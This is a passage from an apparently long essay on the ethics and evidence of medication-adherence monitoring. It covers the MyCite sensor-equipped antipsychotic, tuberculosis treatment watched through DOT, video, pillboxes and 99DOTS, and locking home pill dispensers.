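The sliding scale also leads to a different result for MyCite than in Rahman's example. Nobody had shown that the sensor improved adherence, and the risk for Mr A was serious. When the benefit is low and the risk is high, a refusal needs little justification, and the clinician should more carefully assess a patient who consents.

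### The case for offering the tablet

The main ethical debate about the product appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2018 and opened with *The Ethics of Smart Pills and Self-Acting Devices*. In it, Klugman, Dunn and colleagues (2018) listed better disease management, self-tracking and improved adherence among the promises of digital medicine, and raised doubts about consent and outside influence on patients' decisions.

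The best argument for the tablet is that psychiatrists often do not know whether a patient is taking his medication. If a patient on aripiprazole still hears voices, either the drug is not working or he is not taking it, and these call for different responses. Salmanowitz points out in *Digital Pills*, a commentary written before the US approval, that missed doses can lead doctors to look for solutions to an illness that only seems resistant to treatment. A doctor might double the dose for a man who takes his tablets twice a week. If the man then started taking them every day, he would get far more of the drug than he needed.

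A record could also help a patient who is telling the truth. If his psychiatrist suspects that he has stopped taking his tablets, a record of 28 doses out of 30 should settle the question. Laura Dunn, a Stanford psychiatrist and one of Klugman's co-authors, told the Stanford blog Scope that sharing data could improve the relationship between doctor and patient, much as data from a fitness tracker might. She had not prescribed a digital medicine herself and urged caution.

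Some patients want the record for themselves. In the veterans' trial by Gonzales and colleagues, one said the hardest part was sometimes not remembering whether they had taken their medicine that day. Others said seeing the patch or app reminded them. For these patients, the sensor supports a plan they already have, and nobody else needs to see the data.

These benefits are plausible, but a blank may only mean that the patch came loose, so the record is better evidence that a patient took a dose than that they missed one. A doctor who relies too heavily on blanks could make the opposite mistake, blaming missed doses when the drug has failed. The clinicians whom Gonzales and colleagues interviewed ended up asking the study team about their patients' doses instead of checking the web portal, partly because they thought its data was inaccurate.

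All four people who wrote the 2018 article had advised Otsuka on ethics, according to Scope, although the company did not fund or review the article. Their arguments may still be right, and they raised many of the problems that critics later pressed, but their ties to Otsuka matter when judging the claim that ethicists had endorsed the product. *The First Smart Pill* (Swartz and Friesen, 2023) re-examines that claim in a history of how Abilify became and remained a top-selling drug.

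### Whether a sensor feeds paranoia

The most common objection is that people with psychosis often already fear surveillance. Rahman quotes Paul Appelbaum, who helped devise the scale of treatment pressures, calling it "an odd approach to treatment" to give such patients a pill that tracks them. Eric Swirsky and Andrew Boyd made a similar argument in the 2018 debate. In UIC Today's *Smart pills dumb down medical care, experts warn*, Swirsky calls the choice of patients arguably unethical, but accepts that many people with schizophrenia benefit greatly from taking their medicine consistently.

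Users report milder problems than the objection predicts. In the veterans' trial, clinicians worried about paranoia, while patients complained about the patch and the app. But only four of the 21 people in the MyCite group had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, and clinicians could exclude anyone they thought unfit to take part. In the Japanese study by Kishimoto and colleagues, average symptom scores hardly changed over eight weeks. One patient withdrew after signs of clinical worsening, but a single case cannot show whether the monitoring contributed.

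Other studies of monitoring in schizophrenia suggest the same. According to the review *Ingestible electronic sensors to measure instantaneous medication adherence*, 78% of patients in an early US study of the pill were at least somewhat satisfied with it. The study's high dropout rate may have inflated this figure, because unhappy patients are the most likely to leave. *Capturing Rest-Activity Profiles in Schizophrenia Using Wearable and Mobile Technologies* describes 15 people who were asked to wear an activity monitor. The one who withdrew found it uncomfortable in bed and did not mention suspicion.

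All of these people had agreed to monitoring and were mostly stable. The closest evidence on patients like Mr A comes from *A Survey of Preferences for Sensing Technologies* (Barrera, Ghenciulescu and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 83 people on acute psychiatric wards in Oxford with those of 299 people who had arthritis or other physical conditions. The hospital was holding most of the psychiatric patients under the Mental Health Act (88% in the detailed results, 78% in the abstract).

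| Would you... | Psychiatric inpatients: yes | Physical conditions: yes |
|---|---|---|
| wear a device that tells the clinician if you do not wear it enough? | 59% | 59% |
| allow monitoring 24 hours a day? | 54% | 72% |
| allow data to be sent away and analysed or stored? | 61% | 83% |
| wear an implanted device? | 20% | 37% |

The inpatients were warier of constant monitoring and of implants, but just as willing to wear a device that reported on them to a clinician. Of the 81 who completed a questionnaire on paranoia, 50 had persecutory delusions at a clinical level. Barrera and colleagues did not compare answers by level of paranoia, but at least 16 of these 50 must have said yes to the reporting device, because 49 participants said yes and only 33 had no recorded clinical level of delusions.

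This survey about imagined devices probably makes patients look more willing than they are. Thirty-one people declined to take part, and the team excluded anyone who lacked the capacity to consent to the survey. A device that reports whether someone is wearing it is also less intrusive than one that reports whether they took an antipsychotic. A sensor inside a tablet may feel more like an implant, which half of the inpatients rejected, although 61% said they would accept an internal device if it might save their life.

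So paranoia is a good reason not to give the sensor to Mr A, whose delusion is about a device in his body and who has already cut himself because of it, but it doesn't justify ruling out everyone with his diagnosis. The prediction may still be right for other severely ill patients, since the trials largely left them out. *Digital Phenotyping and Digital Psychotropic Drugs* (Cosgrove, Karter and colleagues, *Health and Human Rights Journal*, 2020) cites research suggesting that mental health apps can increase some users' paranoia and fear of relapse, but offers no comparable data on the pill.

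### Agreeing in order to please the doctor

A patient can fully understand the sensor and still agree to it for the wrong reason. He may not want to disappoint his psychiatrist, or may expect that refusing will make him look as if he is hiding something. Salmanowitz raises the same worry about families. An elderly parent might share the record to reassure his children, and a patient who shares his doses but withholds the activity data might make his carers suspicious.

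Someone in Mr A's position is under greater pressure, because the people offering the sensor also help decide when he goes home. Cosgrove and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers outpatient treatment with a digital drug in place of compulsory inpatient care, and argue that this blurs the line between incentive and coercion. By Wertheimer's test, the hospital's proposal is an offer if it has lawful grounds to keep the patient in and a threat if it does not, but the patient may not know which it is. Courts that attach sensors to their orders raise a further problem, because refusing carries an explicit legal penalty.

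Some evidence suggests that people expect to feel this pressure. In *Acceptability of and Willingness to Take Digital Pills*, Chevance, Fortel and colleagues (2022) asked 2,251 people in France in early 2020 why someone with a digital pill might take their medicine more consistently. Without prompting, 10% of patients and 30% of health professionals mentioned the pressure of surveillance. Respondents linked it to guilt, fear of a reprimand and the wish not to be a "bad patient". One 19-year-old woman said that a patient would want to live up to the doctor's expectations.

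However, almost none of these people can have used a digital pill, because digital pills were not on sale in Europe. The patients in the veterans' trial said they had joined because they wanted help with their medicine or liked the technology. But they said this to members of the research team, so anyone who had joined to please a clinician may not have admitted it. It is reasonable to suspect that patients accepted MyCite to placate their doctors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

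In the French survey, only 35% of patients would take a digital pill themselves, but many of those who refused thought it would suit people with dementia or mental illness, or people under court supervision. One woman wondered why doctors could not use it without asking, though she conceded that this was not very moral. If this attitude is common, a patient with schizophrenia may face pressure from people who would refuse the sensor themselves.

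### Being watched and being believed

Cosgrove and colleagues go further and argue that watching people can control them even without threats. They compare the digital antipsychotic to a panopticon, a prison design in which inmates learn to police themselves because they never know whether a guard is looking. Otsuka's system fits the comparison in one respect, because a patient could feel watched even though clinicians might never look at the data.

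A strong effect should have raised adherence, but the veterans' trial, though small, found no improvement. Discipline could still harm people without changing how many tablets they take, for example by making them anxious at home. *Ethical Questions in Medical Electronic Adherence Monitoring* (Campbell, Eyal and colleagues, 2015) notes that other devices, such as monitors that detect falls at home, made some people feel freer and others feel a need to hide. A sensor could presumably have either effect, depending on the person and on who sees the data.

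In *Smart Pills for Psychosis*, Swartz (2018) is more concerned with whether doctors will believe patients. Swartz has schizophrenia and has been detained involuntarily. She argues that clinicians already discount what people with her diagnosis say, and that prescribing the pill further implies "I don't believe you." Some patients then stop speaking openly because they expect to be misinterpreted. On her account, a psychiatrist who checks the record before asking about the patient's week loses information, because the record cannot show that the tablets make someone too drowsy to work.

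Her objection does not depend on how patients behave, so a satisfaction survey cannot refute it. But the French results suggest that fewer patients share her concern than one might expect. Among health professionals, 60% mentioned a breakdown of trust between doctor and patient, compared with only 5% of patients. However, the most common conditions the patients reported suggest that few of them had a serious mental illness, and people whose doctors generally believe them have less reason to worry.

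She proposes giving patients a real option to refuse treatment, which she thinks also makes them more willing to cooperate. Cosgrove and colleagues similarly object that psychiatry often assumes patients lack capacity and puts access to treatment ahead of consent. They also regard technical fixes for adherence as incompatible with a rights-based approach. This goes too far, because a patient who wants to track her own doses is exercising the autonomy they defend. Their criticism is much stronger when someone else wants the data.

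### What Otsuka's terms allowed

Under Otsuka's *Terms & Conditions of Use* (2024), the patient decided who saw the record. Entering a clinician's code in the app automatically gave that clinician access. Otsuka did not check the codes, so a wrong one could give a stranger access.

Otsuka told clinicians and relatives to respect a patient's decision to disconnect them. A separate consent document covered Otsuka's own uses of the data, so disconnecting a psychiatrist did not by itself determine what the company could do with the data. Patients also had to agree that the system was not "a monitoring program", presumably to protect Otsuka if a patient deteriorated and nobody noticed.

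Every user had to be an adult and "fully able, competent" to accept the terms. Otsuka set out no procedure for a patient who was competent when she joined and later became psychotic. Taken literally, the terms would have ended her right to use the system just when her psychiatrist most wanted the data. But they did not make disconnecting depend on competence, so she could still end his access to the data.

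Pérez Álvarez (2024), in *Digital medication and patients' right of autonomy in Spain*, criticises standard-form contracts of this kind, which patients must accept in full and often cannot understand. He suggests that the prescribing doctor should explain the terms along with the drug. A psychiatrist would then have to tell the patient, in plain language, who can see a missed dose and how to stop them from seeing it.

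In a comment on Salmanowitz's article, Hank Greely asked how much value society should put on the freedom to lie to doctors and to disobey them. Pérez Álvarez offers a legal answer, which is that Spanish law does not require patients to take a prescribed medicine or to tell the doctor whether they are taking it. A patient who no longer wants to share data can remove the patch or not replace it. Once the patient has agreed to the treatment, the treating team can see adherence data without separate permission, but it needs express consent to see information about daily habits unrelated to the treatment. MyCite never went on sale in Spain, so he is describing how the law would apply.

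If a patient is legally incapable, a representative consents on his behalf and must involve him as far as possible. This does not settle the difficult case in which the representative agrees to the patch but the patient keeps pulling it off. Pérez Álvarez is less convincing on why people refuse. He thinks most older people and people with mental illness who reject digital medicines do so because they lack the skills to use the apps. Lack of skill surely matters for some, but 82% of the Oxford inpatients said they would spend time learning to use a new device, and many French respondents objected to the surveillance itself, which training would not address.

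### Switching off during an episode

Salmanowitz asks what should happen when a patient with schizophrenia shares her data while well and changes her mind during a psychotic episode. A woman might agree in March to let her psychiatrist and her sister see her data, then become convinced in June that her sister is selling it to the police and end access for both.

A patient's decision to reject a sensor may be a symptom of her illness. If her only reason is a false belief caused by the illness, she probably cannot weigh the choice properly and lacks the capacity to make it. But a psychotic patient can also have ordinary reasons. If she thinks her neighbours are poisoning her water, but turns off the sensor because her sister rings after every blank entry, the illness has not obviously impaired that decision. The two can also combine, as when an irritating patch becomes unbearable because she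 has begun to see a meaning in the itch.

A clinician looking at an empty portal cannot tell these cases apart. Some patients in the veterans' trial stopped using the sensor because of irritated skin or recurring technical problems, so a psychiatrist who treated every disconnection as a sign of relapse would often be wrong. It would be more reasonable to contact the patient, ask what happened and assess her as usual.

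Even if she lacks capacity, that would not by itself justify keeping the data flowing. One argument for continuing is that her decision in March was sound and should stand while she cannot make another, just as a patient's consent to surgery stands under anaesthetic. But a patient under anaesthetic is not objecting. To keep the sensor working, someone would have to reconnect her account without her agreement and make her wear the patch. That could confirm what she fears, and the resulting record has no proven benefit to her health.

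It is better to let the disconnection take effect and treat her capacity as a separate matter. If she is in danger, the psychiatrist can visit her, involve people she trusts and, where the law allows, consider compulsory treatment, none of which requires the sensor. The same caution applies when a patient switches sharing on. Someone who connects five relatives during a manic episode may regret it, and a tap on a phone does not show whether she understood what she was doing.

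### Agreements made while well

Some of the uncertainty would disappear if patients decided in advance. *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry*, a 2026 article, suggests adding advance directives to ordinary consent so patients can state how clinicians may use their data when their capacity is impaired. It also recommends continuing consent that patients can change or withdraw at any time.

These two proposals can conflict. If the woman wrote in March, "Keep sharing my record even if I object," and objects in June, her psychiatrist cannot follow both the directive and the withdrawal. Ethicists call a directive that binds despite later objections a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. Such a contract makes most sense when the danger is serious and the measure is effective, so the case for using one is weak when the sensor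 has not been shown to improve health or adherence.

A more modest agreement avoids most of the conflict by setting out what people should do if the data stop. The woman might write, "If I disconnect, ring me first. If I don't answer for two days, ring my sister, but don't send the police unless you think I'm in danger." This lets her stay disconnected and still gives her psychiatrist instructions to follow. She should be able to revise it, and staff should not make her sign it as a condition of leaving hospital. There seems to be no study of such agreements with ingestible sensors, so their benefit is also only a prediction.

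Stoychev and colleagues want studies that use ingestible sensors in schizophrenia to formally assess patients' capacity to consent at enrolment, and to help those with borderline capacity reach their own decision. They also want researchers to tell patients that refusing will not affect their care. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 review, warns that continuous sensing could become coercive where psychiatry can treat people against their will. It recommends collecting only data with demonstrated clinical value. By that standard, a clinic would have had no reason to collect step counts and heart rates through MyCite, and only a weak reason to collect its record of doses.

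Patients can use an advance agreement to refuse monitoring as well as to accept it. Mr A's team would first have to tell him that the sensor exists. Once he was well, he could then write that he never wants a device that tracks him, and the next doctor to meet him in a crisis would know his wishes.

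## Tuberculosis treatment watched by people, phones and sensors

Tuberculosis is the strongest case for watching people take their medicine, because someone who stops treatment can infect the people they live and work with as well as harm themselves. The bacteria spread through the air when a person with the disease in their lungs coughs. Stopping an antipsychotic, by comparison, mainly puts the patient's own health at risk. Health services were watching people take tuberculosis medicine long before tablets contained sensors.

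Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infection. *The role of digital health interventions for adults with tuberculosis* (2026) cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024 and 1.23 million died. Standard treatment lasts six months, and some patients stop early because their symptoms have gone and they think they are cured.

Irregular treatment can also cause drug resistance, because too little of a drug kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the hardier ones to multiply. *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy* (Browne, Umlauf and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that new multidrug-resistant tuberculosis is most likely to emerge in patients who take between 40% and 80% of their doses. It also cites a pooled analysis in which patients who took less than 90% of a four-drug treatment had 5.6 times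 the risk of the disease returning. The healthy adherer effect may explain some of that difference, but the difference is large.

The danger that missed doses pose to other people depends on the stage of treatment and the site of the disease. Effective treatment usually makes patients much less infectious within weeks, and tuberculosis outside the lungs rarely spreads. A patient who misses a dose in month five mostly risks their own health, unless the disease comes back.

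### Whether watching people take tablets works

In directly observed therapy (DOT), another person watches the patient swallow each dose and records it. The observer may be a nurse, a volunteer or a relative, and the patient may have to travel to a clinic. If the patient doesn't turn up, staff are supposed to ring or visit. WHO endorsed the method in 1994.

The evidence that DOT cures more people is weak. *Effectiveness of a Mobile Health Intervention (DOT Selfie) in Increasing Treatment Adherence* (Sekandi, Buregyeya and colleagues, 2025) cites a Cochrane review of 11 trials, which concluded that DOT did not improve rates of cure or treatment completion. *Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Story, Aldridge and colleagues, 2019) notes that reviews disagree, and cites one in which DOT led to more treatment success and less drug resistance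 than self-administered treatment, where patients take their tablets unsupervised. In that review, DOT worked better in the community than in clinics, and better when health staff or lay workers observed patients than when relatives did.

Reviews that include non-randomised studies can overstate the benefits of DOT, because people who agree to daily visits may already be more committed to finishing treatment. Randomised trials deserve more weight, but they test DOT as clinics deliver it, which is often badly. A patient who has to cross a city five days a week may lose wages and eventually stop going, so supervision can lead some people to abandon treatment.

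### Filming each dose

In video observation, an app sends the patient's recording of each dose to an observer, who watches it later.

Story and colleagues compared recorded video with directly observed treatment (DOT) in 226 patients at 22 clinics in England. Of these patients, 58% had a history of homelessness, imprisonment, drug use, alcohol problems or mental illness. Patients in the video group filmed every dose, seven days a week, on phones lent by the researchers, and observers messaged them if a clip did not arrive. In the DOT group, a worker watched three to five doses a week and patients took the rest alone.

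In the first two months, 70% of the video group completed at least 80% of their scheduled observations, compared with 31% of the DOT group. Much of this gap arose because only 49% of the DOT group had at least a week of observation, compared with 90% of the video group. Among people who had at least a week, 77% of the video group and 63% of the DOT group reached 80%.

The first of those figures is also generous, because Story and colleagues counted the clips that a software fault had made unwatchable, about 7% of the total, as successful observations. Counting them as failures gives 67% for video and 63% for DOT among people who started, a difference that chance could easily explain. The main advantage of video in this trial was therefore that people were willing to use it.

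The trial did not show that video cured more people. The groups did not differ significantly in sputum tests at two months, treatment completion, loss to follow-up or hospital admissions, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Unobserved doses were not necessarily missed. Case managers had agreed to many of the gaps in the DOT group because patients had other commitments or because they trusted patients to take the tablets alone.

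Sekandi and colleagues found an even wider gap in their analysis of 142 patients over six months in Kampala, Uganda. In the video group, 79% had at least 80% of their doses observed, compared with 10% in the DOT group. But the DOT figures relied largely on patients' reports of whether someone had watched them, and the Covid-19 pandemic had disrupted ordinary care. The video group also received reminders, a loaned phone and about $0.30 of phone credit for each full week of clips, so the trial tested video combined with other support.

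In the video group, 67 of 71 people completed treatment and two dropped out, compared with 61 of 71 and seven in the DOT group. Two people died in the video group and three in the DOT group. A standard two-sided test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.09 for the differences in completion and dropout, although Sekandi and colleagues report both as statistically significant. The results are encouraging but could be due to chance.

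The trial's rules required staff to ring a patient twice within 24 hours of a missing clip and, if they had no reply within 72 hours, to look for the patient at home or at work. If two weeks of searching failed and the patient then missed a clinic visit, staff told the national tuberculosis programme. A visit to someone's workplace could reveal their diagnosis to colleagues, and the reason for the missing clip was often trivial. Patients said that 183 of the 887 missing clips were due to an uncharged battery, 136 to forgetting to film when they took their tablets, and 51 to being too ill to film.

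### Boxes that log opening

A digital pillbox, like an electronic lid, records that it was opened, not that the patient swallowed the medicine. Some versions sound an alarm when a dose is due, and some send a record of each opening to a web page that clinic staff can check.

China has run some of the largest trials. In *Effectiveness of Electronic Reminders to Improve Medication Adherence in Tuberculosis Patients*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2015) assigned more than 4,000 patients to text messages, reminders from their medication box, both or neither. All patients kept their tablets in a box that logged openings, whether or not it gave reminders. The researchers advised doctors to move patients who missed doses to closer supervision or DOT. Box reminders reduced the share of months in which patients missed at least a fifth of their doses, but text messages alone made little difference.

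A later trial, *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2023), tested whether this led to better health. It randomised 24 counties or districts with about 2,700 patients. Patients in the intervention areas had a box that gave daily reminders, and health workers reviewed its record each month and gave extra help to those who were struggling. The intervention had no detectable effect on treatment outcomes or recurrence. Across both groups, the disease returned in about 2% of patients in the year after treatment.

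A South African trial produced a similar pattern. Recorded adherence was 88.5% with reminders and follow-up and 69.7% without, yet outcomes and recurrence did not improve. *Effectiveness of a comprehensive package based on electronic medication monitors* (Wei, Hicks and Zhang, 2024) describes an exception, a trial in Tibet in which treatment success was higher among patients who received the package. But the trial included only 278 people, and its design cannot separate the effect of the monitor from that of the other support.

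### Numbers hidden under the tablets

A cheaper system, 99DOTS, needs only a basic phone. Staff put each blister pack in a paper sleeve with phone numbers printed inside it. Pushing out a tablet reveals a number, which the patient calls for free. Because patients cannot see the next number until they push out a tablet, the correct sequence of calls suggests that they have removed the tablets, but it doesn't show that they swallowed them. A patient who swallows a tablet but has no phone signal appears to have missed a dose.

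Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of the 99DOTS digital adherence technology on tuberculosis treatment outcomes* that 99DOTS had reached more than 500,000 people across India, but few studies had evaluated its effect on treatment outcomes.

The largest test of these technologies is ASCENT, a project that ran trials in five countries. Some patients had a pillbox, and others had a simpler version of the sleeve, a label with a code that they texted to a free number each day. Clinic staff could see the record and respond with anything from a reminder to a home visit. In Ethiopia, staff were to phone patients after one or two missed doses, visit them at home after five in a row and switch them to DOT after more than 14.

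Results from four of the countries appeared in *The Lancet* in March 2025, and KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation's *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025) summarises them. The trials enrolled 25,606 people and compared the devices with standard care, which usually meant DOT at home or in a clinic. A poor outcome meant death, treatment failure, loss to follow-up or a switch to treatment for multidrug-resistant disease. An odds ratio above 1 means patients with the devices had higher odds of a poor outcome.

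| Country | Odds ratio for a poor outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.78 |
| Tanzania | 1.49 | 0.99 to 2.23 |
| South Africa | 1.19 | 0.88 to 1.60 |
| Ukraine | 1.15 | 0.83 to 1.59 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but that does not establish that the devices were as good as standard care. All four estimates favour standard care, and the Tanzanian result is compatible with anything from no effect to a doubling of the odds. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation, which led the research, emphasises cost savings and convenience instead. These are real advantages if outcomes are equal, but the intervals are too wide to show that they are.

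The Ethiopian trial followed 3,858 people for a year from the start of treatment, long enough to detect some recurrences. About 7.4% of the pillbox group, 7.7% of the label group and 7.3% of the standard care group died, relapsed or had another poor outcome. *Rates and Risk Factors for On‐Treatment Mortality Among a Cohort of Adults*, a later analysis of ASCENT data, confirms that the devices did not improve treatment outcomes in any of the five countries.

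Mohamed, Zary and colleagues (2025) pooled 76 studies covering 86,586 people in *The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*. In the randomised trials, the odds of treatment success were 1.14 times as high with digital technology, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.30. The figure for video was 1.53, but it comes from only three trials and its confidence interval, like the overall one, includes no effect.

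More worryingly, the odds of death in the randomised trials were 1.34 times as high with digital technology, and the interval (1.18 to 1.53) excludes no effect. Mohamed and colleagues raise the possibility that 99DOTS left gaps in supervision, but they advise caution. They used raw counts for some trials that had randomised whole clinics, which makes results look more precise than they are. Devices that keep more patients in contact with a clinic can also appear to raise mortality, because the clinic records deaths that it would otherwise have recorded as patients lost to follow-up. The evidence is not strong enough to show that the devices kill people, but it is a good reason to be careful about replacing human contact with digital monitoring.

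### Why better records may not mean more cures

A device can improve the record without changing what patients swallow. In several pillbox trials, the comparison group had a silent box. Patients whose box beeps are more likely to keep their tablets in it, while patients with a silent box may take theirs from a drawer. The group with beeping boxes would then have better records even if both groups took every dose. Video has a similar effect when it replaces weekday-only visits, because it documents weekend doses that patients were already taking.

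Even when patients take more doses, the effect on health may be small. Most people who start treatment finish it. In Ethiopia, nearly 95% of patients in every group completed treatment or were cured. Half of the poor outcomes there were deaths, many of which may have been due more to late diagnosis or other illness than to missed tablets. Recurrence accounted for 27% of the poor outcomes and dropping out for 16%.

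By a rough calculation, about 74 of 1,000 such patients would have a poor outcome, and about 32 of those 74 would drop out or have a recurrence. If a device prevented a quarter of those 32 cases, the total would fall from 74 to 66. A trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to detect a change that small reliably, and more if it randomised whole clinics. The calculation leaves out any deaths that better adherence might prevent. It suggests that the null results rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

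Many programmes count a patient as successfully treated if records show that they completed the course, even if no test has confirmed that the bacteria are gone. A device that improves attendance can therefore raise "treatment success" without curing more patients. Recurrence is a better measure, but Mohamed and colleagues reviewed only three studies that measured it, and two of those found no difference.

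### Sensors against human observers

Browne and colleagues tested the Proteus sensor, which signals from the stomach to a patch on the skin, in patients at two public tuberculosis programmes in southern California. First, 77 patients used the sensor while health workers watched them take their doses. The sensor detected 680 of 685 observed doses (99.3%), excluding six days on which the patient was not wearing the patch or had not connected it. Including those days would lower the figure to 98.4%.

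The researchers then assigned 41 patients to the sensor alone and 20 to DOT five days a week. If the sensor did not confirm a dose on a working day, staff texted the patient that day and phoned within 24 hours. The sensor confirmed 93% of prescribed doses, compared with 63% for DOT.

Most of this difference arose because DOT did not cover weekends and public holidays. Patients were supposed to take their tablets every day, so an observer who works five days a week can confirm at most 71% of doses. Of the 702 doses that DOT failed to confirm, 538 fell on weekends and 46 on public holidays. When Browne and colleagues excluded those days, along with doses that doctors had told patients to skip, the figures were 95.6% for the sensor and 92.7% for DOT, which is not a significant difference. The sensor could also confirm weekend doses, which could matter because daily treatment appears to work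 better than treatment with gaps.

The trial did not show whether using the sensor cured more people or prevented relapse. All the patients were past the first phase of treatment, had no bacteria visible in their sputum and had no sign of drug resistance, so they were among the patients least likely to infect anyone.

When the researchers randomised them, every participant said they would rather continue with the sensor than return to DOT, and the health departments asked the team to let patients keep it until the end of treatment. This preference is unsurprising, because the participants were volunteers who had already used the patch for two or three weeks. Still, many of them were poor and did not have English as their first language, which counts against the idea that only wealthy enthusiasts like such devices. They complained mostly about the patch, which they wanted to be smaller or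 removable between doses.

Researchers have also put the sensor in capsules with tenofovir and emtricitabine, a drug combination that protects people from HIV. A study described by Alipour and colleagues found that the body absorbed the drugs equally well with and without the sensor. The sensor can therefore be used to track doses, but this finding does not show that tracking prevents infections.

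The case for tracking is different with HIV prevention drugs because the person taking them is healthy. If they miss doses, they may catch HIV and later pass it on, but they are not a danger to anyone now. The record is also unusually sensitive because it shows that someone takes an HIV drug, which might lead a partner or relative to draw conclusions about their sex life. In a small study reported by Alipour and colleagues, 80% of patients who had taken a sensor with the painkiller oxycodone for a week said they would use a digital pill for a long-term condition and share the data with their doctors. People may feel less comfortable sharing a record of HIV prevention, particularly with anyone other than a doctor. A person who declines the sensor should still be able to get the tablets, because withholding them would increase that person's risk of catching HIV.

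### When refusing treatment endangers other people

A person with infectious tuberculosis who refuses treatment and keeps going to work exposes others who have not agreed to the risk. This weakens the usual objection to compulsory treatment, which is that competent adults may make decisions that damage their own health. A laboratory can also test whether someone is coughing up tuberculosis bacteria, whereas compulsory psychiatric treatment often depends on a disputed prediction of what a patient might do.

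This argument supports protecting other people, which can be done without forcing the patient to take tablets. Under WHO's 2017 ethics guidance on tuberculosis, treatment should be voluntary and detention is a last resort. The guidance allows involuntary isolation in narrow circumstances, such as when a person is known to be infectious and still refuses treatment after health workers have tried all reasonable ways to help. It rejects forced treatment even then, because an isolated patient no longer endangers the public. Similarly, under English law a magistrate can order an infectious person to stay in hospital but not to accept treatment.

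An isolated patient who refuses treatment may remain infectious, and so detained, for a long time. This puts severe pressure on the patient to accept treatment, and some people will regard it as forcing treatment indirectly. But the patient still decides what enters their body, and health workers have a reason to keep looking for a treatment the patient will accept.

The limits also apply to monitoring. A nurse might tell a patient, "Film your tablets, or we'll ask a court to keep you in hospital." By Wertheimer's test, this is an offer if the patient is infectious and the legal grounds for detention already exist, because the video gives them a way to stay at home. If the patient is no longer infectious, it is a threat. In the English trial, 84 of the 226 patients had tuberculosis only outside the lungs, so the danger to others would rarely have justified compelling those 84.

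Missing data are poor grounds for detention. A run of missing video clips may mean that a patient has stopped treatment, or that their phone has been stolen. Before asking a court for a detention order, health workers would need to find the patient, ask what happened and test whether they are infectious.

### Less intrusive, or easier to extend

For a patient who would otherwise have DOT, remote monitoring is usually less intrusive. In the English trial, DOT took patients an average of 29 minutes a week, while filming took about 13 (1.8 minutes a dose). Filming also meant that nobody had to come to the door, where neighbours might notice. But a clip shows the patient's face and perhaps their bedroom, and a few of the Ugandan patients struggled to find a convenient place to film.

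The same app is an additional intrusion for a patient who would otherwise take tablets unsupervised, and falling costs make that patient more likely to be asked to use it. The high cost of home visits used to force clinics to decide which patients needed watching and to trust the rest. Story and colleagues estimate that six months of DOT five days a week cost £5,700 per patient, compared with £1,645 for daily video, so a clinic could watch more than three patients by video for the price of watching one in person.

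Story and colleagues report that services have already used video monitoring with children as young as 12, and suggest that it could also help people with hepatitis C. Browne and colleagues describe the number of people a sensor system can follow as "essentially unlimited". Some of these patients will welcome the help. But the argument from harm to others does not automatically apply to everyone the technology can monitor, and trials have not shown that remote monitoring improves cure rates enough to justify imposing it for the patient's own good.

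A clinic could offer video to anyone who finds it easier than a visit, but require supervision only while a patient poses a real risk to others. In the English trial, observers kept records until treatment or the study ended. A patient who is no longer infectious and has taken every dose for two months could reasonably ask to stop being observed by video.

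## Pill dispensers and electronic bottles in the home

The case for home dispensers and electronic bottles depends on whether they help the person who uses them. The main argument for supervising tuberculosis treatment is that it protects other people from infection, which does not apply to most of the medicine people keep at home, such as blood pressure tablets. The user is often old and takes several medicines a day, and the buyer is often a worried son or daughter.

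### What the device does after a missed dose

A plain weekly pillbox can't alert someone who misses a dose, though the leftover tablets will show it. An electronic device can remind the person again. *Effect of a customized digital adherence tool on retention in care* describes a Tanzanian trial of the Wisepill, an internet-connected pillbox, for people taking HIV medicine. The system texts each participant half an hour before their usual dose time, and again an hour after that time if the box has not signalled an opening.

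Other devices escalate a missed dose by texting or phoning a relative, or by alerting a pharmacist, nurse or clinic. Depending on the device, a missed dose can lead to a beep, a call from a daughter or a call from a psychiatric team, which may have the power to start a compulsory admission.

A locking dispenser guards against the opposite mistake, taking too much. A relative or nurse loads several days of doses, and the machine releases one at each set time. Suppose a man with a poor memory takes his eight o'clock tablets, forgets, and goes back at nine. If the box is open, he may take the evening tablets as well, and with some drugs for diabetes or heart rhythm that could put him in hospital. The locking dispenser keeps the evening compartment shut. Some machines also lock away a dose left uncollected after a set period, so he can't take the morning tablets at five in the afternoon and the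 evening tablets at six.

With the lock, he can no longer choose when to take his tablets, although he can still refuse them by leaving them in the cup or tipping them into the sink. He may want to delay a diuretic, which makes him urinate more, until after a long bus journey, or take a weekend's supply to his sister's house. If he sleeps late, the machine may withhold the dose and report it as missed.

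Someone who has twice taken a double dose may welcome a locked dispenser. It is different if a relative installs one against his wishes and keeps the key, because an adult with capacity is entitled to keep his own tablets and to take them at inconvenient times or not at all. Giving him a key or a code for early doses would preserve some of that choice but weaken the protection against double doses.

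It is also unclear how much a dispensing machine adds to ordinary help. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Home Care Medication Management Program for the Frail Elderly* describes a trial in which nurses coordinated care for older people who had either a dispensing machine called the MD.2 or a simple pill organiser. In results published in 2013, people with a nurse had better health over the year than people without one, but adding the machine did not improve their health further.

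### Better adherence in schizophrenia, but no fewer symptoms

The most favourable of the main trials tested a dispenser called the Med-eMonitor. *Digital Adherence Technologies Show Promise for Patients With Serious Mental Illness* (Samuel and Nathan, 2026) describes how Velligan and colleagues randomised 142 people with schizophrenia at a community mental health centre to one of three groups for nine months. One group had the dispenser, one had usual care, and one had weekly home visits from a therapist, who set up pill containers, signs, alarms and checklists and helped them organise their belongings.

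*Effectiveness of M-Health Interventions to Improve Medication Adherence in People with Schizophrenia* describes a dispenser that beeped, warned patients who were about to take the wrong medicine, recorded complaints about side effects and alerted staff to missed doses. Staff followed up by phone.

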